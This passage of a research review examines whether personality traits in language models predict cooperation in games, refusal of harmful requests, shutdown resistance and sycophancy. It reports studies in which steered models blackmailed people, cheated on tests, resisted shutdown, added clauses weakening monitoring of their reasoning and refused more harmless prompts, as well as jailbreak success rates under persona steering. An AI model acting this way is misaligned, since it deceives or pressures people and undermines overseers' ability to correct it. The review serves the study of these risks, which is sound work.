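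GPT-4 Turbo's results also suggest that the wording mattered more than the trait. The model followed the human pattern when the prompt changed from "extremely" low to plain low openness, and again across the higher levels, but not when the prompt switched from one set of adjectives to the other. All these models are now old, and Hartley and colleagues did not test any that reason at length before answering.

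An evaluator who wants a more cautious agent can ask for caution directly. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (November 2026) compares Big Five descriptions with statements about risk itself, such as one that calls risk-taking unwise. It reports that a parameter fitted to the agents' choices rose with both kinds of prompt, but ranged only from 0.07 to 0.92 with the Big Five descriptions, compared with 0.00 to 1.35 with the statements about risk. The Big Five descriptions also had the unrequested effect of changing how the agents learned. That is inconvenient for a developer, but it is also what one would expect if a broad trait description influences many kinds of behaviour.

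### A prisoner's dilemma over ten rounds

To study cooperation, researchers mostly use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both players score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

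Repeating the game changes how much each choice earns in total, because players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. One common strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The table shows what a player would earn over ten rounds.

| Opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect | Cooperate, then defect in round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
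| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 | 32 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 32 |

A model with a high cooperation rate earns 30 points when its partner also cooperates and nothing when its partner doesn't. Researchers need both the rate and the points to tell whether a model is cooperating sensibly.

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play this game against five fixed strategies, with 100 ten-round games in each condition. The opponents were the three in the table, one that chose at random, and one that cooperated until the other player defected, then never cooperated again. The models first played without a personality prompt, then with their own Big Five scores in the prompt, taken from a questionnaire each had answered twenty times.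 Finally, the researchers changed one score at a time to 1 or 5.

Agreeableness had by far the strongest effect. When it was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent, and GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less with every opponent. When it was set to 5, GPT-4o cooperated more with opponents that always defected or played at random, where cooperating is most disadvantageous. The other traits had smaller and less consistent effects.

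Even when the models received only their own scores, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with the random player and the constant defector, and earned fewer points. GPT-5 cooperated almost all the time with partners that reciprocated, but its cooperation rose only modestly with the random player and hardly at all with the constant defector. Before it received its scores, GPT-5 had often defected in the last round, when no punishment could follow, which earns the extra 2 points in the table. After it received them, it mostly stopped defecting in that round.

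Sakai and colleagues conclude that newer models can take on a personality and still act strategically. This is plausible, but three models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and GPT-5 adapted to its opponent only when it was made more agreeable. At the lowest agreeableness, it defected even against tit-for-tat, which earns 14 points instead of the 30 it could get by cooperating.

### Trait or description?

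Sakai and colleagues argue that the models can't merely have been following the prompt, because a model that only matched "agreeable" with "cooperate" would cooperate with everyone, whereas theirs adjusted to the opponent. However, a model can follow a description and still change its play when it is losing. And at the lowest agreeableness, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did behave the same towards every opponent, the pattern the researchers expect from simple matching.

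The most revealing condition is the one in which each model received its own scores. If GPT-4o's agreeableness of 4.27 described a disposition that already governed its play, repeating the number back should have changed little. Instead the model became markedly more cooperative. The number seems to have worked as a new instruction, much as a questionnaire about independent judgement changed what models did next in the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues. (A person might also act more kindly after hearing that she is kind, so the comparison doesn't rule out a trait altogether.)

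Human players show a weaker and less consistent pattern than the models. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment in which personality predicted people's choices in the prisoner's dilemma only when they played for real money, and the traits that mattered were low neuroticism and high openness. In another experiment, with repeated games, agreeableness did predict cooperation. No personality trait moves a human population from frequent cooperation to none, and the models had no money at stake.

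Activation steering offers a better test, because the prompt need not mention personality. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, towards or away from each Big Five trait while it played. Steering towards agreeableness raised its median rate of cooperation with a player that always defected from 0 to 0.44. Against a player that moved at random, the steered model retaliated after 25 per cent of defections instead of all of them.

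When two copies steered to be agreeable played each other, they served 60 per cent fewer years in the game's imaginary prison than two unsteered copies. But agreeable and conscientious players got the worst individual results. The same trade-off appears without a trait description in the prompt, which is decent evidence for the causal claim. However, this evidence comes from one model and one set of payoffs, and the steering directions, like other persona vectors, may partly capture play-acting.

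Ong and colleagues also let the model announce its move beforehand. The unsteered model then made a different move in a median of 70 per cent of cases, and the agreeable one did so in 0 to 10 per cent, depending on the opponent. They interpret this as evidence that agreeableness promotes honesty, but the lower rate may be a by-product of cooperation, since a player that always promises to cooperate and then cooperates never lies. Another reason for doubt is that warmth training made models less accurate with users.

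There is also some evidence that the HEXACO trait of honesty-humility affects sharing. In *Interpolative Decoding*, a model decided how much of $100 to share with an anonymous coworker, and it gave more as the researchers strengthened that trait. The traits ranked in the same order as in human studies. However, describing a fair and modest person to the model comes close to telling it to share.

### Choices that build on one another

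*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a race between AI companies, which is a little closer to running a business than ten rounds of cooperate or defect. In each round, a company picks Safe, which moves it forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves it by 1.5 and earns it more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and ends unpredictably. The leader wins a prize of 100, but may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback grows with the share of rounds in which the leader chose Unsafe, so early choices affect every later one.

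Some prompts gave the company's executive a persona, defined either by an attitude to risk or by a belief about whether rival firms gain from mutual restraint. In races with three to five companies, the link between a company's position and its Unsafe play could depend on both the model and the persona. Pham and colleagues point out that the personas are prompt conditions, not measured traits, so this result is not evidence about a model's default character. In an earlier experiment where people played the two-player version, later Unsafe choices were associated with the opponent's last move, with being ahead or behind, and with the player's own first move. The opponent's last move and the player's position are circumstances of the race, but the player's first move could reflect either temperament or a guess about the opponent.

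Pham and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the expected payoff, and changing the labels for the two choices could change later moves. An Unsafe choice may therefore reflect a scoring or arithmetic error rather than boldness. The same problem applies to any study that infers boldness from a model's moves without checking its calculations.

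No study from 2026 appears to have trained a Big Five trait into a model and then measured how it gambles or cooperates, or to have varied an agent's personality while its choices had real consequences. The nearest evidence is the ethical training by Kutasov and colleagues that reduced blackmail, but it taught values rather than personality traits and took place in simulated offices. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) takes a different approach that may prove more useful. It looks for traits in agents' behaviour and requires each feature to carry over between tasks, so it doesn't depend on a persona prompt or the agent's description of itself.

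### When cooperation or caution doesn't help

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners get the best joint outcome by keeping quiet, but their silence makes it harder to convict the guilty. Similarly, if an AI system that checks another system's work cooperates with it by overlooking its errors, both may score well while the people relying on the check are harmed. A study of cooperation between AI agents should therefore measure the effects on people outside the game.

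Unconditional cooperation may not get the other player to cooperate. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, from April 2026, GPT-4 agents played the prisoner's dilemma with human participants under one of three personas. The cooperative persona tried to maximise the joint outcome, the selfish persona tried to maximise its own, and the fair persona valued fairness but still put its own outcome first. Only the fair agents overcame the machine penalty.

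Caution can fail in the AI race. Suppose one company chooses Safe for nine rounds while its rival chooses Unsafe every time. The cautious company advances 9 steps, while the rival advances 13.5 and wins the prize. The rival's chance of a setback is 10 per cent in the mildest version of the game and 90 per cent in the harshest, the same as if both companies had chosen Unsafe. If both had chosen Safe, they would have shared the prize with no risk of a setback. The cautious company's restraint makes the winner safer only if it leads the rival to slow down, and a trait score for caution doesn't measure whether an agent can bring that about.

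## Whether personality changes resistance to instructions

An assistant at work mostly follows instructions, rather than choosing its own moves as a model playing a game does, so much of its safety depends on which instructions it refuses. Researchers have tested whether models refuse harmful requests far more than whether they accept legitimate correction, such as an order to stop.

### Training on 66 personality statements

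*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* describes a training method that makes models refuse harmful requests without showing them any during training. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues call it Latent Personality Alignment. They took 66 statements about conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability from a public collection of questionnaire items. In the main version, every statement describes an undesirable trait, such as "I insult people", and the model learns to answer "I do not agree with this statement".

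Almost any assistant would give that answer already, so ordinary training on it would teach very little. The method therefore makes the question harder from inside the model. While the model processes the statement, an algorithm looks for the change **δ** to its internal activity **h** that pushes it hardest towards agreeing. Training then adjusts the model so that it disagrees anyway. In symbols, training looks for the parameters that minimise

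max over ‖**δ**‖ ≤ ε of Loss(**h** + **δ**)

Here ε limits the size of the change, and the loss grows as the right answer becomes less probable. Suppose a model disagrees with "I insult people" with probability 0.99. If the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, it is only 0.01, so training has almost nothing to correct. If the worst change lowers the probability to 0.30, the loss rises to 1.20, and even this easy question becomes useful for training.

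The training took minutes on a single graphics processor. In Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, it reduced the attack success rate to zero or nearly zero on most tests, which covered direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness hardly changed. The usual form of this training uses 75 times as many examples (4,947 harmful requests), plus 165,297 harmless prompts to repair the damage it does to the model's abilities.

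The method also worked on two other small models, though less completely. Llama-3-8B became much safer, but the usual training protected it slightly better against some attacks. Mistral-7B, which started with much weaker safety training, still answered 33 per cent of direct harmful requests, down from 79 per cent. Merzouk and colleagues gave it only 8 rounds of training instead of 30 and did not adjust the settings, so its results could probably improve.

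After training, three of the five jailbreaks succeeded on Mistral only 1 to 3 per cent of the time, while a plain harmful request succeeded 33 per cent of the time. This is odd, because a model that had acquired a general aversion to harm should refuse the plain request most reliably. Perhaps the training mainly made the model more resistant to attempts to change its behaviour.

### What the controls show

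If personality explains the result, the content of the statements should matter. Merzouk and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on other versions:

- In the inverted version, the model learned to agree with statements such as "I insult people" and disagree with ones such as "I love to help others".
- In the shuffled version, the researchers assigned the answers at random.
- In the irrelevant version, the statements concerned artistic interests, intellect and sociability.
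- In the broadest version, the model trained on all 3,767 statements in the collection.

All of these versions could eventually reduce attack success on direct requests to 5 per cent or less. Teaching a model to describe itself as insulting and careless therefore made it answer fewer harmful requests, the opposite of what a simple trait explanation predicts. But these versions also severely damaged the model's general knowledge. At about the same attack success rate, the main version scored at least 19 per cent higher than any other on a short form of MMLU.

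The controls show that pressure of this kind can lower attack success whatever the statements say, perhaps partly because a damaged model is bad at answering anything. The choice of statements does affect how much ability the model keeps, which is some evidence that the safety-related traits matter. This evidence is weakened because versions that included desirable statements, with agreement as the right answer, also lost general ability, even though they taught the same character. For example, rejecting "I am indifferent to the feelings of others" expresses the same trait as accepting "I am concerned about others".

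In the main version, unlike most of the others, the right answer is always "I do not agree". The model may have learned to keep saying no under pressure, which is useful against a jailbreak but need not involve conscientiousness. Merzouk and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that disagreement with bad traits corresponds to a narrow direction of suppression inside the model. They say the next step is to compare this direction with the one for refusing harmful requests. A good control would be to train a model to give the same "I do not agree" answer to statements unrelated to safety, such as "I enjoy poetry".

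The training prompt permits the model to decline questions that conflict with its values and supplies a sentence for doing so. Attack success was still only 4 per cent without that part of the prompt, so the model's resistance did not depend on it.

The training also made the model more reluctant to answer harmless questions. On 1,000 prompts that only look dangerous, such as questions about chemistry or cybersecurity, Qwen3-8B refused 53 per cent before the training and 66 per cent after it, so it answered over a quarter fewer of them. With the usual adversarial training, it refused 99 per cent. Merzouk and colleagues reasonably conclude that general reluctance does not explain the whole fall in attack success, but it may well explain part of it.

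The study reports no personality scores after training, which is the largest gap in the evidence. It doesn't show whether the model became more agreeable, more conscientious or calmer on any other measure. The collection includes "I contradict others", with disagreement as the desired answer. A model that took this literally would refuse users less often, yet the trained models refused more often. The experiment is good evidence that a little training on personality statements can make small models refuse more, but weak evidence that a change of personality is the reason.

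### One persona with opposite effects

Activation steering is another way to compare traits with refusals. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave models the same Big Five personas through prompts and through steering. They tested the models with about 380 harmful requests on subjects from medicine to privacy, and another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

When prompts set the persona, the results were much as the trait words would suggest. A persona low in conscientiousness was among the two most dangerous single-trait personas in all four standard models, with attack success rates from 35 to 47 per cent. The personas also ranked similarly across models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. This is the best evidence so far that a described trait has a predictable effect on refusals. It agrees with the experiments by Fitz and colleagues, though a model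 told to be careless may again simply be following that instruction.

Steering produced a very different ranking. When the researchers prompted Llama-3.1-8B to adopt a persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness, the attack success rate was 3.8 per cent, close to the model's normal 3.3 per cent. When they steered the model towards the same two traits, the rate was 81.8 per cent, higher than for any other steered persona, including the one modelled on the dark triad. The unsafe answers were coherent and on topic, so steering had not just scrambled the text.

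The gap remained when Li and colleagues matched how strongly steering and prompting expressed the persona in harmless conversations, which suggests that it did not arise simply because the steering was stronger. In the same check, the careless persona moved the other way, from 41.4 per cent with a prompt to 29.5 per cent with steering. Li and colleagues also found the reversed ranking at weaker steering, with a correlation of −0.90, although the reported significance level fits a comparison of only about five personas.

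Still, part of the 78-point gap is not specific to the conscientious, agreeable persona. Steering made Llama unsafe in general, as these averages across personas show.

| Model | Attack success when prompted (%) | Attack success when steered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9 | 3.5 |

The persona was about 20 points worse than the average for steered personas in Llama. Under steering, the choice of persona hardly mattered in Gemma-3-27B, where rates were between 9.5 and 11.7 per cent, or in Qwen3.5-27B, where they ranged from 1.5 to 5.2 per cent. The persona also did worse in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons before answering. Steering towards the conscientious, agreeable persona gave a rate of 60.0 per cent there, compared with 28.8 per cent for a neutral one. QwQ-32B, another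 reasoning model of the same size, showed no clear pattern. QwQ's written reasoning referred to safety policy and corrected itself more often than DeepSeek's did, though the researchers consider this observation tentative.

### What a trait label covers

Li and colleagues offer a partial, geometric explanation. In Llama, the direction they computed for high conscientiousness points partly away from the direction associated with refusing, so adding it weakens refusal, regardless of what "conscientious" ordinarily means. Neuroticism was the only trait whose direction pointed towards refusal. The explanation works best for single traits in Llama and doesn't fully account for combinations of traits or for other models.

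A plausible reason for the overlap is that conscientious people in human writing finish the work they are given. A direction computed from such writing could contain a lot of diligence, and an assistant made only more diligent might carefully complete a harmful task. When a prompt describes a conscientious person, the model can also draw on what else it has learned about responsible people, including that they don't help criminals. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

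The way a persona is presented to a model can affect its resistance to attacks, even when the presentation is entirely in text. Adding five harmless example conversations to the persona prompt lowered the average attack success rate from 31.6 to 2.8 per cent in Gemma, but only from 25.2 to 22.5 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B. In Llama, harmless examples without any persona also gave a low rate, so some of the benefit probably comes from the examples themselves.

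A label such as "high conscientiousness, high agreeableness" is therefore not enough to predict how often a model will refuse. An evaluator also needs to know which model it is and how the trait was produced. Llama-3-8B refused more after Merzouk and colleagues trained it to reject careless and hostile self-descriptions, but the closely related Llama-3.1-8B refused far less when Li and colleagues steered it towards conscientiousness and agreeableness. Ordinary users of a hosted chatbot can't steer its internal activity, so the danger from steering mainly concerns models whose weights anyone can download and companies that use steering to give their products a personality.

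### Resistance to shutdown

Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests more firmly might also make it resist a legitimate order to stop more firmly, but neither Merzouk's team nor Li's tested how models respond to correction or shutdown.

Models sometimes resist shutdown. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) cites studies that found this tendency systematically in leading models, and notes that researchers have explained it by instrumental convergence. That explanation doesn't require a personality, but personality could still have an effect, because models with the same task might differ in how readily they act on a reason to keep running.

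There appears to be no study that compares models' trait scores with how often they resist shutdown, though the literature is scattered and one could easily exist. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, an invented word switched on a model's unsafe mode. The word also moved every Big Five score except openness in a consistent direction across five versions of the model. But researchers had deliberately trained the unsafe mode, and a score that changes with it may not predict whether an ordinary assistant will accept an order to stop. The available evidence on shutdown concerns emotions and beliefs about consciousness, which only partly overlap with human traits.

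### Desperation and calm

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories back through the model to find the pattern of internal activity typical of each emotion. The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When the researchers raised the painkiller dose that a user reported taking and changed nothing else in the message, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the one for "calm" grew weaker.

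They then returned to Anthropic's blackmail scenario. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised the early version's rate, and adding the "calm" pattern lowered it. The desperate pattern also grew stronger without any steering as the model reasoned about how little time it had left.

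The same patterns affected cheating. When the researchers gave the model programming tasks it could not complete honestly, adding desperation made it exploit flaws in the tests more often, and adding calm made it do so less often. In some runs with added desperation, the model's reasoning looked composed and methodical while it cheated. A supervisor reading the text for signs of panic would have found none in those runs, and a questionnaire about stress might fail for the same reason.

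This is fairly good causal evidence that something like an emotional state can affect how a model responds to a threat of shutdown, though it comes from one model and from the company that built it. An informal case study, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, reports a similar effect in Google's Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed an executive in about two-thirds of runs of the same prompt. Steering the model along a direction from calm to desperate raised or lowered that rate. A direction associated with the decision itself was also visible inside the model, but it could not be used to control the rate.

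Psychologists distinguish a state, such as feeling desperate this afternoon, from a trait, such as becoming desperate easily. Anthropic found that the emotion patterns mostly reflect what is relevant to the model's current or next words. When the model writes a story, for example, they follow the character's feelings. The experiments therefore changed a temporary state, and their connection with personality is only indirect. They also support the view that circumstances matter, since a deadline or an impossible task was enough to activate the desperation pattern.

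Post-training seems to change how readily some emotions appear, and that tendency is closer to a trait. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training increased the activity of patterns such as "gloomy" and "reflective" and reduced that of intense ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Nobody seems to have tested whether this change makes a model more or less willing to accept shutdown.

A neuroticism score could also hide the difference between desperation and nervousness. A person prone to either would score high, but adding desperation increased blackmail, and so did reducing nervousness, as if the model had lost its hesitation. A developer who simply lowered a model's neuroticism might remove both the desperation that leads to blackmail and the nervousness that helps prevent it. A moderate amount of anger also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company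 about the affair and so gave up the threat it could have used.

Anthropic warns that training models to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the models to hide them. This warning is also relevant to personality statements such as "I get stressed out easily", which the model learns to reject in Merzouk and colleagues' work. Their method works on internal activity, so it may change the underlying patterns more than ordinary training on the same sentence would. To find out whether the model had become calmer, researchers would have to measure something like the desperate pattern before and after training.

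### Models that claim to be conscious

GPT-4.1 normally denies that it is conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained it on 600 short questions and answers in which it says it is conscious and has feelings but is still an AI. They then asked it about twenty preferences that the training had not mentioned. In a reply to readers, Chua explains that the training answers must avoid subjects such as anger at being shut down, because otherwise the researchers would be teaching the preferences they meant to test.

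The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about shutdown. It objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said that it wanted a lasting memory and more autonomy and that it deserved moral consideration. Its answers changed most on self-preservation, autonomy and privacy of thought. They did not clearly change on safety testing by simulated attacks or on wanting a physical body. The researchers also trained comparison models, including one that learned to deny consciousness in equally short answers, so the training format is unlikely to explain all the changes.

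The effect was weaker in two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. It was much stronger when the researchers used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious. Role-play is therefore a serious possibility, since conscious machines in fiction often fear being switched off. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 showed similar preferences with no extra training, although they express uncertainty about whether they are conscious rather than claiming to be.

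The models' behaviour changed less than their statements did. In one task, a simulated user asked GPT-4.1 to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI models. When invited to make changes, the trained version sometimes openly added clauses that limited the monitoring. Chua and colleagues saw no attempts to sabotage a task, and the models kept helping even with work they said conflicted with their preferences. The results show that changing what a model says about itself can also change what it says about oversight, but not that the model would resist an actual order to stop. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests measure stated preferences.

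The finding matters for personality, even though consciousness is not a Big Five trait, because a developer might encourage claims of consciousness to make an assistant seem warmer. The trained models expressed more empathy towards people and more reluctance about being monitored. A user rating them for kindness could miss the change in their attitude to oversight.

Ishikawa and colleagues trained five small open models to express feelings and intentions, this time including self-preservation. One of their hundred questions is "Do you want to continue existing?" The models gave themselves higher rewards for more human-like answers. Because any extra training can damage a model, the researchers compared them with versions trained to answer in the opposite way.

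The human-like versions were less likely to change their answers in response to users' opinions or objections, but they did worse on a test of truthfulness. This resistance is useful when a user is wrong, but it would be less desirable if it extended to a developer who had found a fault, especially in a model that had also learned to say that it wants to continue existing. Ishikawa and colleagues measured performance on ordinary benchmarks, not reactions to shutdown, so their experiment doesn't show whether the resistance extends to developers.

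### Whether one trait could do both

A useful trait would make an assistant refuse harmful requests more often without making it more likely to refuse in general or to resist legitimate correction. After Latent Personality Alignment, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on the harmless prompts rose by 13 percentage points. A legitimate order to stop is also harmless, so the model might resist that more often too. The extra reluctance might not extend to a developer's orders, which look very different from questions about chemistry, but the result is a reason to test whether it does.

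Conscientiousness looks more promising because it includes respect for rules. An assistant that follows good rules would refuse to help a criminal and would stop when its developers told it to. But conscientiousness also includes persistence, and an agent that is strongly driven to finish its work has one more reason to avoid being switched off. Questionnaires add these tendencies together. Suppose an evaluator uses four statements from the same public collection and gets these ratings from two assistants.

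| Statement | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| I try to follow the rules | 5 | 2 |
| I do things by the book | 5 | 2 |
| I follow through with my plans | 2 | 5 |
| I make plans and stick to them | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Both assistants get the same conscientiousness score. If their answers matched their behavior, A would be easy to interrupt, but B might not be. Scoring rule-following and persistence separately would at least let a researcher look for this difference.

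Some experiments suggest that calm makes models safer, while others suggest the opposite. Adding calm made Claude blackmail less often, and training on three traits, including emotional stability, made small models refuse harmful requests. However, the refusal study did not separate the effect of emotional stability from that of the other two traits, and the blackmail study did not measure refusals of harmful requests. In contrast, reducing nervousness made Claude blackmail more often, and neuroticism was the only trait whose direction favoured refusal in Llama. Calm might help most when it replaces desperation but do harm when it replaces caution.

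No experiment described here changed one trait in one model and then measured both refusal of harm and acceptance of correction, so some trait may make a model do both. But a disposition to consider both what an instruction asks for and who has the right to give it is more like a set of values than a level of warmth or diligence. The ethical training by Kutasov and colleagues is a better example of how to instill this disposition, because it taught the assistant to reason about why an action was right. Even an assistant with the right values would need some way to check who is speaking, since an attacker can claim to be the developer.

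## How to test the claim

Conscientiousness is hard to test because one score combines respect for rules with persistence. "More agreeable assistants are more sycophantic" is an easier claim to start with, because it specifies one trait, one behaviour and the direction of the link between them. It can still mean three things, and each would take a different result to refute.

- Prediction: assistants with higher agreeableness scores are more sycophantic in later tasks. A study would refute this if it covered enough assistants to rule out any correlation large enough to matter.
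- Cause: making an assistant less agreeable makes it less sycophantic. An experiment would refute this if the assistant clearly became less agreeable but its sycophancy fell no more than under similar changes that left the trait alone.
- Usefulness: the agreeableness score improves a forecast of how sycophantic an assistant will be. A trial would refute this if forecasts for new assistants were no more accurate with the score than without it.

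### Scoring sycophancy

In a sycophancy test, users should be correct in about half the cases, and the assistant should lose marks for contradicting them when they are. A test that only counts how often an assistant endorses users' mistakes would give a perfect score to one that contradicts everybody. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar flaw in R-Judge, a test in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

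A weak assistant may also endorse a mistake because it doesn't know the answer. To allow for this, the evaluator can first ask each question in a separate conversation with no opinion attached, then count only the questions that the assistant answered correctly in that conversation.

How far an assistant goes to please users also matters. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic. Whether the model refused or complied accounted for only 29 per cent of the variation in those scores. The average was 3.27 when users demanded praise for their intelligence and 1.72 when they wanted help with something unethical, so a test of one situation is a poor guide to the other. These figures need some caution, because the main judge was one of the Gemini models tested, and Keough and four people close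 to him checked its scores.

### Testing prediction

The agreeableness scores must first be repeatable. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, suggests repeating a questionnaire until the 95% confidence interval for the average is narrow enough, for example ±0.2 on a five-point scale. Even that may be too wide for comparing assistants, since many score within a tenth of a point of each other. The evaluator should also reword the statements and change the order of the answers, then check that the assistants keep roughly the same ranking.

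The questionnaire and the sycophancy test should be run in separate conversations, because answering questions about a behaviour can change it, as Kocielnik and colleagues found. The test should also use new tasks that don't resemble the questionnaire items. If the questionnaire includes "I avoid arguments" and the test describes an argument and offers a choice of responses, a correlation may only show that the assistant answers similar questions similarly. Someone who hasn't seen the questionnaire scores should write the tasks and keep them unpublished until the test is run.

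Finally, the evaluator should preregister the prediction, which means filing a dated plan of the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Lin considers this essential because answers from language models are so easy to collect. A researcher can try twenty prompts and five ways of scoring, then report only the combination that worked. The plan for this example would state the expected direction, the smallest correlation that would matter, the models to include and how to treat refusals.

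Wang and colleagues show what can go wrong without these precautions. Across seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) followed most of these rules in testing a questionnaire about models' own behaviour. Contreras preregistered the study, put every statement in a fresh conversation and repeated it thirty times. The scores were repeatable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. He also had 151 people rate the models' answers to ordinary requests, but the average correlation between self-report and these ratings across the five traits was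 only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

The same study shows why the choice of judge matters. For a trait Contreras calls responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with ratings from people who had read a sample of the same answers. An evaluator who used only AI judges might have concluded that the questionnaire worked. Questions with known answers avoid much of this problem, but someone still has to judge matters such as whether an assistant has overpraised a bad poem.

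### How many models the test needs

Suppose 12 independent models give a correlation of 0.50 between agreeableness and sycophancy. To find the 95% confidence interval, a statistician converts *r* to its inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh *r*, because the sampling error of atanh *r* roughly follows a bell curve with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models. In this example, atanh 0.50 is 0.549 and the standard error is 1/√9, or 0.333. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.104 to 1.203, which converts back to correlations of about −0.10 to 0.83. The data are so imprecise that they are compatible both with no link and with a link far stronger than almost any in human personality research.

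The number of models needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation *r*, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is approximately

*n* = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh *r*)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the 80 per cent chance of success. For *r* = 0.20, a typical value for a human trait, atanh *r* is 0.203. Dividing the sum of the two constants, 2.80, by 0.203 gives about 13.8. Squaring that gives about 191, and adding 3 gives a required sample of about 194 models.

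| True correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.40 | 47 |
| 0.50 | 29 |

With twelve models, an evaluator could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.73 or stronger. Refuting the prediction claim also takes many models. Even if the observed correlation were exactly zero, the evaluator would need about 97 models for the confidence interval to exclude 0.20.

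Repeated runs don't count towards the number of models needed, but they make each model's average more accurate. This helps because noisy measurement makes real correlations look weaker. The reliability of the human ratings in Contreras's study was between 0.31 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect. At 0.62, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.20 × √0.62, or 0.157, and a study would need about 314 models to detect it. More conversations per model would bring that number closer to 194, the number needed with perfect reliability, but never below it.

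Models from the same developer share training data and methods, so testing a second one partly repeats the first test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they more often give the same wrong answer if they come from the same company or have the same architecture. One pair of related Llama models did so in 97 per cent of such cases.

Similarity between models from the same developer reduces the effective sample size, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an evaluator tests 200 models, ten from each of 20 developers, and two models from the same developer typically correlate at 0.7 on both agreeableness and sycophancy. For estimating the correlation between the two traits, the sample is equivalent to about 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 37 independent models. That is enough to detect a correlation of 0.50 but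 not one of 0.30.

There are probably fewer than 194 independent assistants, so a comparison of default characters can find or rule out only a fairly strong link. Researchers should state in a preregistered plan which results would leave the question open.

### Using personas to get more cases

One way around the shortage is to have a single model play many characters. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) did this to study agreeableness and sycophancy. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open models play each of them. Each model rated every character on 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then answered, in character, 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. A program classified the answers as agreeing, disagreeing or partly agreeing.

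In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with users significantly more often. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B, but only 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, it was −0.48. The smallest model agreed with everything, whichever character it played. (The paper's abstract reports a standardised effect as large as 2.33, but the highest value in its detailed results is 1.28, which is still large.)

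With 275 cases, these correlations are much more precise than any comparison of a dozen models, but they measure something different. They show that many models portray an agreeable character as agreeing, which is close to what the word means. Similarly, describing a persona as confrontational is close to instructing the model to argue. Most of the prompts also concerned opinions, so agreement was not always a mistake.

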